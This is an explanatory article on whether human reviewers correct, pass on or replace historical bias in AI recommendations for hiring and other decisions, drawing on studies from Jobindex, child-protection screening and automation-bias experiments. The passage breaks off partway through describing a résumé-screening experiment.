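# Human oversight of biased AI recommendations in managerial decisions

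## How bias in past data reaches a manager, and what correcting it means

Human oversight of AI recommendations means that a person checks an AI system's advice before an organisation acts on it. In management, this advice may be about whom to interview or promote, which proposal to fund, how to staff a project or how long the work will take. The system usually learns from records of past cases, which contain the results of human decisions, including unfair ones. Organisations rely on the manager who reads the advice to notice when it is wrong.

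A recommendation is an AI system's score, ranking or yes/no advice on a case that a person then decides. That person, whether a line manager or a recruiter, is the reviewer, and a decision against the recommendation is an override. Human review means checking individual recommendations before they take effect. "Human oversight" is the broader legal term, which also covers monitoring the whole system. Historical bias is a systematic error or group disparity that a model learns from records of past decisions or outcomes.

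Researchers disagree about how human review affects historical bias in AI recommendations. Some expect reviewers to correct the bias, while others expect them to pass it on or replace it with their own preferences. Critics of mandatory review add that it can reassure people while changing little. Most of the direct evidence comes from hiring. Evaluating that evidence requires knowing how bias enters a recommendation and what would count as correcting it.

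### How a model learns from biased records

A firm may want software to predict which applicants will do well, but doing well is hard to define, and the firm can observe it only for the people it hired. Developers therefore use a substitute they have on record, called the label, such as who got the job or what score an assessor gave. In training, the software adjusts its internal weights until its predictions come close to the labels, and nothing in the procedure separates a label that reflects merit from one that reflects an assessor's prejudice. *AI Fairness in Practice*, a workbook from the Alan Turing Institute (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), says that biased earlier judgements become the model's "ground truth".

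Managers write many of these labels themselves. Benson, Li and Shue (2021), in *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, studied 30,000 management-track employees of a large retail chain that rated its staff on both performance and "potential". Women had higher performance ratings on average. Their potential ratings were 8.3% lower than men's, and they were 14% less likely to be promoted, according to Somers's article on the study for MIT Sloan. Women went on to outperform men with the same potential rating, which suggests that their lower ratings were not accurate forecasts. Benson and colleagues attribute 30% to 50% of the promotion gap to the difference in potential ratings. A model trained to predict "potential" from such files would reproduce the managers' misjudgement in the scores it gives them.

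How much of the bias in a label survives into the prediction? Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, measured this by adding a known bias to real data. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, each with an admissions score between 4 and 20, and treated the scores as the truth. Then they raised the men's scores and lowered the women's by a random amount averaging *b* points, and trained models on the altered scores. To measure the result they made a male-presenting and a female-presenting version of each application and compared the predictions for the two. For a model that estimates the altered scores as well as its features allow, the average gap is:

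gap = gap under the true scores + 2*b* × (*p*ₘ − *p*f)

Here *p*ₘ and *p*f are the probabilities, based on the features alone, that the male version and the female version come from a man. 2*b* is the gap the altered labels create between men and women. The bracket measures how much the features reveal about gender. If they revealed nothing, the bracket would be zero and this comparison would show none of the added bias.

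In the admissions data, the bracket in the formula was 0.91, so nearly all of the bias passed into the predictions. The gap under the true scores was −0.64, a slight disadvantage for men. With *b* at 2.5, the highest value in the experiment, the formula gives men an advantage of about 3.9 points, on a scale where most applicants score between 10 and 17. When the model picked the top 20% of applicants, the share of women fell to effectively zero. The average true score of the admitted class also fell, because weaker men had displaced stronger women. Islev and colleagues chose the size and shape of this bias, and a real firm's past prejudice is unlikely to be so even, but bias passes from labels to predictions in the same way whatever its size.

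### Proxies and missing groups

Deleting the gender field from the data does little to remove bias, because other features, called proxies, correlate with protected traits such as gender. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI résumé screening, lists postal code, university and use of language among these proxies.

In the best-known case, Amazon built a tool between 2014 and 2017 to rate résumés for technical jobs from one to five, and trained it on a decade of the company's hiring records (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). The tool gave lower ratings to résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", or named either of two all-women's colleges. Removing the gendered terms did not help, because the model used other proxies. Islev and colleagues found the same problem under controlled conditions. They removed names, pronouns and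 other gendered cues from applications, then tried to predict gender from what was left. Given a random man and a random woman, their model still ranked the man as more likely to be male about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The Amazon case is usually explained by past recruiters having favoured men, but Islev and colleagues point out that the same pattern can arise from fair labels. Suppose some quality matters for the job, differs on average between men and women, and is missing from the data. A model will then use gendered words as a stand-in for it and give two equally good candidates different scores. Something like this probably produced the −0.64 in their admissions data, since the gap vanished once they gave the model richer information about applicants. For a reviewer, this means that a marked-down résumé doesn't prove earlier managers discriminated, and that a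 firm with no history of discrimination can still end up with a biased model.

The third route is under-representation, where the records contain too few people from some group for the model to learn what predicts success among them. Policy documents give this route a lot of attention, perhaps more than it deserves. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) took seven standard datasets, covering subjects such as income, credit and medical images, and deliberately corrupted the training data but not the test data. They imitated biased labels by changing some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and under-representation by deleting members of the group. They then compared the true-positive rate, the share of people deserving a favourable answer who get one, between groups.

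On census data about income, the gap between men and women started at 0.08. Changing a fifth of the women's favourable labels widened it to 0.21. Deleting four fifths of the women from the training data left it at 0.09, and it reached 0.21 only when every woman was deleted. On most of the other datasets, even deleting the whole group changed little.

The biased labels did more harm when the remaining features were strong proxies for group membership. In the income data, those features predicted gender very well, and the harm was large. In two other datasets, one on employment and one on reoffending, the features predicted group membership poorly, and changing every favourable label in the disadvantaged group to unfavourable did not widen the gap by a statistically significant amount. A model that cannot distinguish the groups spreads the harm across both. A typical personnel file is likely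 to contain both biased labels and strong proxies, such as names, schools, career breaks and club memberships.

None of the seven datasets records managers' choices, and in other settings it can matter a great deal when people are missing from the training data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 test by Buolamwini and Gebru in which commercial face classifiers erred on up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, and attributes the difference to training sets built from the faces that were easiest to find. A firm with few women therefore has reason to test its model on women, though adding more women's files with the same biased labels may not help. When Ceccon and colleagues changed only a fifth of the favourable labels, leaving the group out of training produced a gap no larger than including it did on most of the datasets.

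Once the model is in use, its recommendations shape the decisions that become the next round of records. *Fairness Is Not Enough* describes this as a feedback loop. Reviewers are part of the loop too, since the next model will learn from their decisions.

### Unfair gaps and wrong levels

Historical bias covers two faults that need different checks. A group disparity is a difference in a model's output between groups of people, such as lower scores for women than for equally qualified men. A systematic misestimation is a consistent error in one direction, regardless of group. For example, if a firm's records understate how long its projects took, a model trained on them will consistently underestimate project durations.

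Systematic error and group disparity can each occur without the other. If a model underestimates the duration of every project by 30%, comparing teams won't reveal the error because it affects them all equally. Someone has to compare the forecasts with the actual finishing dates. To detect a group disparity, the firm has to compare groups, which requires knowing who belongs to each one.

Adding the same margin to every forecast corrects a uniform underestimate, but a disparity between applicants needs a different remedy, because adding the same number of points to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The potential ratings at the retail chain had both faults, because they underestimated women's later performance relative to men's.

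### What the manager receives

A manager who receives a recommendation sees little of this history. The recommendation may be a score, like Amazon's one to five, which leaves the manager to decide what score is high enough. It may be a ranking, which puts candidates in order without showing whether the top one is any good. A shortlist shows only the top of the ranking. Some tools give a plain yes or no. Language models can add a written assessment with reasons.

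Language models bring in bias from outside the firm's own records because they learn from huge collections of general text. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, tested three models that convert text into numbers so that software can match résumés to job descriptions. They attached names associated with Black or white men and women to 554 résumés, matched these to 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and looked at who made the top 10%. This gave 27 tests, one for each pairing of model and occupation. Men's names came out ahead in 51.9% of the tests and women's in 11.1%. White-associated names came out ahead in 85.1% and Black-associated names in 8.6%.

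Other models show different biases. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports regressions that estimate the effect of each trait on hiring, with the others held constant, for ten language models in their base versions. The effect of being Black ranged from −0.07 for Gemma 3 to +0.04 for GLM 4. The effect of being female was zero or slightly positive in all ten, while the effect of being over 40 was negative in several. A manager who assumes that the software is biased against women and compensates for it could add to an existing bias in women's favor on some of these models.

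The broadest recent evidence on how widely managers use such tools comes from a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, which the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) presents in full. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, an OECD policy brief drawn from it, reports that 90% of US managers say their firms have at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

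These numbers rest on a definition broad enough to include software that allocates shifts, and the tools need not use AI. For tools that evaluate workers, such as those that set targets or sanction poor performance, adoption drops to 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan. Narrower definitions and different survey methods also give lower figures. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), cites a survey in which only 14.5% of firms used algorithmic management, and Desmarais (2025), writing for Euronews, reports a study for the European Commission that put the share of workplaces automating managers' decisions at about a quarter. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, which found that more than two thirds use AI regularly but that average use is only 1.5 hours a week. None of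 these surveys measures how often managers see a recommendation when deciding about a person. However, EPRS finds that most current applications assist managers and leave the decision to them, so some form of human review is normal.

In the OECD survey, US managers commonly believed that the tools reduce bias in decisions, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. Across all countries, 27% of managers who use the tools said they had trouble following the logic of the output.

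A reviewer can misuse advice in several ways. Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its reliability warrants. Leslie and colleagues divide it into over-reliance, where people miss a fault because they trust the system, and over-compliance, where they follow the system despite contrary evidence in front of them. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, where people discount algorithmic advice even when it is better than their own judgement. Selective adherence is following advice when it fits one's prior view or preference and overriding it when it does not. A selective reviewer may appear balanced because their record contains many agreements and many overrides.

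### Corrected, compared with what?

Correction means that the reviewer makes the final set of decisions less biased than the AI's recommendations were. Studies and policies often shift from this comparison to one of two others. One compares the final decisions with those the reviewer would have made without the AI, which is what a firm needs to know before it buys the tool. The other compares them with a fair standard, which is what matters most to an applicant.

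There is more than one standard of fairness. A simple one is the selection ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the other's, so 1 means equal rates. Another is equal true-positive rates, which means that qualified people have the same chance of being selected whichever group they belong to. Leslie and colleagues warn that such standards can conflict and that someone has to choose among them for each case. Equal selection rates are a reasonable requirement when two groups are equally qualified.

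Suppose equal numbers of equally qualified men and women apply, and the AI recommends 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Three reviewers each handle the same pool.

Reviewer A reverses 20% of all recommendations at random. Reviewer B rejects 20% of the recommended men and 5% of the recommended women, and accepts 5% of the unrecommended men and 20% of the unrecommended women. Reviewer C does the opposite, favoring men over women.

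| Who decides | Men selected | Women selected | Selection ratio | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60% | 40% | 0.67 | none |
| Reviewer A | 56% | 44% | 0.79 | 20% |
| Reviewer B | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 14% |
| Reviewer C | 65% | 35% | 0.54 | 11% |

Reviewer A improves on the AI but still falls short of equal rates. The table doesn't show how A would decide alone, so we can't tell whether A does better with the AI than without it. If A alone would have picked 52% of the men and 48% of the women, a ratio of 0.92, the firm would get fairer results by switching the software off. Reviewer C makes the recommendations worse. But if C alone would have picked 70% of the men and 30% of the women, a ratio of 0.43, the tool has made C's decisions fairer. A reviewer can pass one comparison and fail another, so a study that reports only one can mislead in either direction.

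A improved the outcome without noticing anything. Because the AI had recommended more men than women, reversing recommendations at random removed more men than women and added more women than men. Reversing a share *r* of recommendations at random multiplies the gap between the groups by 1 − 2*r*, which here shrinks it from 20 percentage points to 12. At *r* = 50% the gap disappears, because every candidate then has a 50% chance of being hired, whatever the AI recommended.

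A's random reversals make selection less accurate. Suppose half of each group is qualified. Of every 100 men, the AI recommends all 50 who are qualified and 10 who are not. Of every 100 women, it recommends only 40, all of them qualified. The AI therefore judges 90 of every 100 people correctly. After A's reversals, that falls to 74.

B's perfect ratio does not show how well B identifies qualified people, because the rates in the table are the same whether B picks at random within each group or can tell who was misjudged. If B picks at random, 40 of the 50 qualified men and 40 of the 50 qualified women get through. This satisfies both fair standards, but the same number of qualified women get through as under the AI alone. The groups are equal because B turns away ten qualified men, and B is right about only 80 people in every hundred. If B can tell who was misjudged, the same numbers of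 rejections and acceptances let through 48 qualified people from each group, and B is right about 96 in every hundred.

B also needs to see the people the AI turned down. If B gets a shortlist of only the recommended candidates, B can reject some of them but can't bring back anyone the AI left out. In that case, 48% of the men and 38% of the women remain, a ratio of 0.79, which is no better than the result of A's coin-tossing.

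The override rate is the easiest figure for a firm to log, but it doesn't show what a reviewer detects or how their overrides change the ratio. Reviewer A overrides most often and detects nothing. Reviewers B and C override at similar rates, 14% and 11%, but move the ratio in opposite directions. To tell the reviewers apart, a firm has to compare recommendations with final decisions by group. To judge whether B's choices were good, it also has to learn how the people turned out.

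## The case that human review corrects biased recommendations

The argument for human review has three premises: reviewers have information about a case that the model lacks, they can recognise an unfair recommendation, and they have to answer for the decision, which gives them a reason to check the recommendation carefully. If all three hold, final decisions should be less biased than the recommendations. Laws that require human review are based on this expectation.

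The first premise is the easiest to support. A model works from whatever the firm has recorded, while a manager may also know that a candidate's worst sales year was the year their largest client went bankrupt. Evidence that experts act on such knowledge comes from outside management. At Georgia State University, academic advisers used software that flagged students at risk, and Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied the logs of 5,269 meetings that five advisers held with students. For each kind of help an adviser could give, they tested whether giving it was still related to the student's later results after accounting for the information available to software. Five kinds passed this test, and from that they estimate that two in three of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on knowledge the software lacked. The advisers' notes mention money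 troubles, career plans and personal circumstances. The test isn't conclusive, because help that benefits every student equally would also pass it.

Recognising a bad recommendation is harder. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child protection office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault temporarily displayed wrong risk scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. They did detect errors, but a faulty score can clash with the case file. Historical bias may produce no such clash, since it can shift many scores by a modest amount and leave each one looking reasonable.

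Researchers have tested the third premise least. In the same county, supervisors had to document their reasons for overriding the tool's strongest recommendations. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that supervisors still overrode these recommendations for 21% of the children concerned. But nobody varied how accountable the supervisors were, so the figure doesn't show that accountability improved their decisions.

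Reviewers also need some independence from the score, and experts can have a good deal of it. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two similarly accurate models for a selective US university. The models gave 73% of applicants different scores on a one-to-ten scale. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. Where the scores differed, officers admitted about 4.4% of applicants when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant.

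The officers were clearly not just repeating the number on the screen. But admission was rare, and the margin of error allows for an effect of about one percentage point, a quarter of these applicants' admission rate. Both models were also trained on the same university's past decisions, so the experiment could not detect the effect of a bias they shared.

### Recruiters at Jobindex

The most direct test in hiring comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and recruitment agency. For each vacancy, a Jobindex recruiter searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contacts about 23 people who might suit the job. Since 2023 the recruiter has first seen a list of 100 candidates recommended by an AI system, which the recruiter can use or skip. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters used the list for 37,070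 of them and skipped it for 21,695. The search results hid candidates' names, photos, birth dates and gender.

Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance with the selection ratio, which is women's selection rate divided by men's. They call it conditional demographic parity, because an analyst can restrict it to qualified people, but in their main results they counted every CV that was online that month. Kaya and Bogers inferred gender from first names when candidates had not stated it.

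To see what the AI would have done alone, the researchers assumed that Jobindex automatically contacted its top-ranked candidates for each job, and as many of them as the recruiter had actually contacted.

| Group of candidates | Women-to-men ratio, monthly average |
|---|---|
| AI's top picks, all jobs | 0.699 |
| Contacted from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
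| Contacted by recruiters who used the list, in total | 0.854 |
| Contacted by the same recruiters through later manual searches | 0.876 |

On the jobs where recruiters used the AI's list, the AI's own top picks had a ratio of 0.710, and the people recruiters chose from that list had a ratio of 0.791. The recruiters partially corrected the AI's bias, but women were still behind.

The comparison with recruiters working alone gives less support to human review. Candidates whom recruiters chose from the AI's list were slightly less balanced than those whom recruiters found without it, at 0.791 against 0.813. The overall figure for recruiters who used the list was higher, at 0.854, only because they then searched for themselves. If the two sources combine roughly in proportion to their size, about three quarters of the people these recruiters contacted came from their own searches. Most of the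 improvement therefore came from adding people the AI had not offered, which a manager with a fixed shortlist cannot do.

The advantage over recruiters alone is also smaller than Kaya and Bogers report. Their text gives 0.063, but the means in their table differ by 0.041. The larger number matches the difference between the later manual searches and recruiters alone, so it is unclear which comparison their significance test covers.

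Even the 0.041 may be due more to the jobs than to the AI. Recruiters decided for each job whether to open the list, often based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy looked. The AI produced its lists the same way whether or not they were opened, and its top picks had a ratio of 0.710 on the jobs where recruiters used the list and 0.699 across all jobs. That implies a ratio of roughly 0.68 on the jobs where they skipped it, so the two sets of jobs already differed by about 0.03 before recruiters did anything. The finding that recruiters improved on the AI's list doesn't have this weakness, because it compares the same jobs.

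Chance explains little of the improvement here, although random overrides can narrow a gap without any judgement. Recruiters choosing at random from the AI's list of 100 would, on average, have matched the list's ratio, which was 0.659 on these jobs, but the actual recruiters reached 0.791. Chance is a more plausible explanation for manual searches, because the whole database holds nearly as many women as men, so adding random CVs from it moves the ratio towards 1. But to raise the ratio from 0.710 to 0.854, more than half of the people contacted would have to be chosen at random. That is unlikely, because recruiters would then be contacting people from unrelated occupations.

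Candidates' replies also suggest that the balanced selections did not come from careless picking. Careless picking should have drawn fewer positive replies, but the balanced selections drew very slightly more (a correlation of 0.067). However, a positive reply shows only that the candidate was interested, and Jobindex does not know who got hired.

The ratio is harder to interpret as a measure of fairness because its baseline is everyone with a CV online rather than everyone qualified for the job. Suppose a database has equal numbers of men and women, but four in five of its electricians are men. An even-handed search for an electrician would contact four men for every woman, a ratio of 0.25. If the vacancies leaned towards male-dominated trades, the overall ratio would fall below 1 even if the recruiter and the AI were both fair.

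Kaya and Bogers partly address this by comparing contacted candidates with the CVs in the same job category. Women were still under-represented in about 85% of the 87 categories. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 in childcare, where 64% of the CVs are women's. Job category is only a rough proxy for qualification, but the choice of baseline alone does not explain the shortfall. Kaya and Bogers did not split these figures by whether the recruiter had used the AI, so they can't show whether review narrowed the gap among comparable candidates.

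It is also not known how the recruiters did this. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may aim for diversity, "consciously or subconsciously", but the recruiters could not see gender in the search results. They might have inferred it from other details, as the admissions model in Islev and colleagues' experiment often could. Or they might have picked better matches. The AI's higher-ranked candidates included relatively more women than the rest of its list, so choosing the strongest candidates would by itself have raised the share of women.

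Hiding candidates' names and photos may be the real reason Jobindex's recruiters are now fairer than the AI. The AI learned from candidates' responses to jobs that recruiters had sent them, and Kaya and Bogers think it may have absorbed bias from the years when recruiters still saw names and photos. If so, the masking deserves as much credit as the review. Differences between individual recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance, which is consistent with this explanation, since correction by a few vigilant people should have produced larger differences.

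Only one of the two researchers, Kaya, had access to the data, and Kaya works for Jobindex. This is a reason to try to replicate the result elsewhere, particularly at a firm that assigns the AI's list at random.

### Call screening in Allegheny County

The other evidence that human review corrects bias comes from outside management, in child protection. Agency staff receive reports of possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to "screen in" the family, meaning to investigate it. An investigation can lead to help but is also a burden, so the concern is that an algorithm selects too many families from a disadvantaged group.

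Since August 2016, call screeners at Allegheny County's child welfare agency have been given a risk score from 1 to 20. The first version of the tool used records such as earlier reports, criminal history and use of public services to predict whether the agency would later remove the child from home or receive another report. Cheng and colleagues compared the staff's decisions up to May 2018 with a hypothetical rule that screens in every child scoring 15 or more. The rule would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The staff, who could see the scores, screened in 61.8% of Black children and 52.8% of white children, a gap of 9 points.

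Shortly before the paper appeared at a conference, the county sent the researchers better data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran all the analyses with the new data and reported these results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
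| Staff alone, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The main finding held in the second analysis, where staff still more than halved the tool's gap. In the first analysis, the gap had been 9 points for staff using the tool and 11.3 for staff working without it, but that difference almost disappeared in the second. The accuracy result reversed. The tool had matched later events 4.5 percentage points more often than staff did, but in the second analysis it matched them 2 points less often. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate.

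The choice of cut-off also matters. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 partly because it would screen in about as many children as the staff did. In the corrected data, however, it would screen in about 59% of Black and white children combined, while the staff screened in about 47%. On the original data, Cheng and colleagues found a smaller gap for staff than for the tool at every cut-off from 10 to 20, although 15 gave the second-largest gap for the tool.

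Interviews suggest that some staff recognized the tool's bias. Nine of the 13 caseworkers and supervisors interviewed said that it scored families too high if they had a long record of contact with public services, and too low if they did not. Five caseworkers said they took account of racial bias in who gets reported. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by the research team, describes a worker who dismissed a prison sentence from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the family's present situation. Others said they never looked at race, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome".

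The pattern of overrides fits the supervisor's account better. In the original data, staff departed from the hypothetical rule for about 36% of children. Reversing that share of the rule's decisions at random would have cut the gap from 20 points to about 5.5, whereas the staff's overrides cut it only to 9.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the narrowing to staff screening out 22.3% of all Black children against the tool's advice, but only 17.6% of all white children. Those percentages are misleading, because the tool would have screened in many more Black children. Given the same recommendation, staff were slightly more likely to screen in a Black child for investigation than a white child. They screened out 31% of the Black children and 35% of the white children the tool would have screened in, and they screened in 45% of the Black children and 40% of the white children it would have screened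 out.

This need not mean that the staff were biased. Families with the same recommendation could have different scores, and more Black children scored in the very highest range, where the county's default was to investigate. But the staff shrank the gap by often disagreeing with the tool for reasons less related to race than the score was, not by singling out Black families whom the tool had misjudged. A caseworker who judges by the current allegation rather than the family's record with the county will weaken a disparity built into that record without thinking about it.

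Some of the apparent overrides were decisions against scores that staff never saw. Because of the software fault, staff saw wrong scores for some families until December 2017. Cheng and colleagues used corrected scores throughout, which was sensible for working out what the tool would have done.

A newer study of the county suggests instead that the tool, and its default of investigating the highest-scoring reports, reduced racial disparities in the staff's own decisions. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, from before and after the tool was introduced. Before it, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool cut that gap by 3.3 points. The reduction was largest, at 6 points, among the highest-scoring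 reports, for which staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation.

Rittenhouse and colleagues call Cheng's comparison "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to decide alone, but it is still the comparison that tests whether human review corrects the tool's recommendations. Vaithianathan has a stake in the newer study's result because she led the development of similar tools. The overall gap also widened again in later years, although the narrowing at the highest scores lasted.

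### A randomised trial in Colorado

Allegheny County gave every screener the tool at once, so any comparison with staff alone has to rely on earlier years. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) avoided that problem with a randomised trial, also in child protection, in a large Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomly assigned the households of 4,681 children so that the team deciding whether to investigate could see a risk score from 1 to 20 for only half of the households. Teams had about five members and were free to ignore the score. According to their notes, they looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

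The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires an investigation of some allegations regardless of the family's score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened in such a group. They took the children whose teams had no score, ranked them by the score the algorithm would have given them, and assumed that the agency investigated the top 30%, the same share it investigated in practice.

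Teams with the score had smaller gaps in investigation rates by race, ethnicity, gender and family income than this algorithm-only rule would have produced. The rule would also have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams did without any score, so people prevented a disparity that the algorithm would have introduced for these groups.

The algorithm seems to have helped the teams make decisions about Black children. Without the score, teams investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than the rate for other children. Access to the score lowered the rate for Black children by about 13 percentage points, and the fall was steepest among those with low scores. These estimates are fragile because only about 4% of the sample was Black, some subgroups contain fewer than 30 Black children, and the estimate of the 13-point fall is imprecise.

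Taken alone, the smaller gaps could have the same explanation as in Allegheny County. Teams were about as likely to investigate a child with a low score as one with a high score, and seeing the score barely changed that. Decisions so weakly related to the score will pass on little of its disparity, whether the decisions are good or bad.

The children's later health and the results of investigations show that these teams did not override the score at random. Children whose teams had access to the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. That estimate narrowly missed the usual standard of significance, but a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by a statistically significant 0.05 standard deviations. The agency achieved this by choosing better which families to investigate, without investigating more of them. Investigators found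 injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it had not.

It is less certain that people improved on the algorithm in this respect. Teams with the score had slightly less harm than Grimon and Mills calculated for the algorithm alone, even under assumptions that favour the algorithm, but the difference was within the margin of error. They also withdrew an earlier version's finding of a highly significant narrowing of the gaps in harm between groups, because it rested on a statistical software error. The corrected estimates are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

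The teams in Colorado had information that the algorithm lacked, an advantage many managers don't have. The algorithm worked mainly from a family's history with the agency and had no access to the new allegation, which the team heard read aloud before anyone looked up the score. The teams' notes suggest that the score helped them focus on what the algorithm left out, such as who had custody and what had changed since the last report. Grimon and Mills think this division of labour may have been essential. A recruiter checking an AI's ranking of résumés is often reading the same résumés that the AI has already processed. Unless the recruiter also has an interview, a work sample or some knowledge of the team, the first premise of the argument for review may not hold.

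## The case that reviewers pass the bias on

A recruiter with only the résumés the AI has already processed could still catch its mistakes by reading them carefully. People who expect reviewers to pass bias on doubt that managers will do this. They argue that the recommendation replaces the manager's own search for evidence, so even an unprejudiced manager will approve a biased ranking. This is automation bias, which psychologists studied in aircraft cockpits long before companies used AI in hiring.

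### Wrong advice and missed warnings

In the late 1990s, for *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly test scenarios where they could rely too much on automated aids. In their account, people use the machine's signal as a shortcut and stop checking for themselves.

This can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error, roughly what Leslie and colleagues call over-compliance, is acting on wrong advice, such as interviewing a weak candidate because the AI ranked him highly. An omission error, roughly their over-reliance, is missing a problem because the AI did not flag it, as when a manager never opens a strong candidate's file because the AI ranked her low. A model that has learned to favour men makes both more likely, and the omission is harder to catch because nothing on the screen prompts the manager to look.

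In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both errors in a simple flight simulator. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that required them to press a button. Half of them had an aid that announced the events and told them what to press. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students with the aid knew it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

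Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, and students with it missed 2.44. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, because it helped them with the ordinary events. They gave about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the students without it.

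An aid can therefore improve average performance while causing errors in the cases it gets wrong. In the simulator, those cases were spread across different kinds of event. If a hiring model has learned a bias, its mistakes fall mostly on one group, so a firm's hiring could improve on average while that group does worse.

### Why people follow the advice

Reviewers may pass the bias on because following advice saves effort. A manager can accept a ranking with a click, but rejecting it means reading the files and perhaps writing down a reason. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. Similarly, recruiters put in less effort when they had a better AI. People may not notice that they are saving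 effort. The students in Skitka's study reported trying equally hard and finding the task equally difficult whether or not they had the aid.

Reviewers may also pass the bias on because they trust the machine. In the labelling experiment, people with more favourable attitudes towards AI corrected fewer of its errors. But people can follow a machine too readily without overestimating it. The students in Skitka's study thought that about 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when 94% were, and they still followed most of the wrong ones. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task tended to make more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and they answered the question after the flights, so some may have been explaining their mistakes.

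A third explanation is divided attention. The joystick task never stopped, and checking a gauge meant looking away from it. Skitka gave other participants written scenarios about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear plant to find out whether people dismiss contrary evidence or fail to look for it. In each scenario, a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and the text stated how reliable each was. People showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that users of automated aids fail to check other information, rather than dismissing it once they have it.

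The scenarios removed both the competing task and the need to search for information, so they can't show which mattered more. They also made the evidence unusually easy to use. A résumé next to a recommendation is visible too, but it has no stated reliability, and the manager has to read and interpret it. People can also look at contrary information without taking it in.

Skitka tested whether a second person or a reminder to check would reduce errors, using 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside each instruction measurably reduced commission or omission errors. Telling students that they had to verify every instruction didn't help either. Explaining the two errors and how to avoid them reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors. A firm that adds a second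 approver to an AI shortlist therefore can't assume that the second person will look for candidates the AI left out.

### The University of Washington experiment

Unlike the cockpit studies, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) examined bias against a group of people. It tested whether people pass on racial bias when they screen résumés with an AI. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations, which let them set the size and direction of the bias.

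Each participant screened candidates for four jobs, with four minutes per job to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men, and another two were of the same race as each other, either Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The résumés signalled race through names and through roles such as treasurer of an Asian student union. The jobs came from 16 occupations, half of them high-status, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, and half low-status, such as housekeeper and usher.

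The first job came with no AI advice. For the other three, a green tick or red cross beside each résumé showed the AI's recommendation. One set of recommendations was neutral, with ticks for one white and one non-white candidate. Another was severely biased, with ticks for both candidates of one race and neither of the other. The third was moderately biased, favouring one race about three quarters of the time. Wilson and colleagues based that rate on how strongly three real text-matching models, which Wilson and Caliskan had tested earlier, favoured white candidates. Some participants instead saw biased recommendations that favoured non-white candidates. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate.

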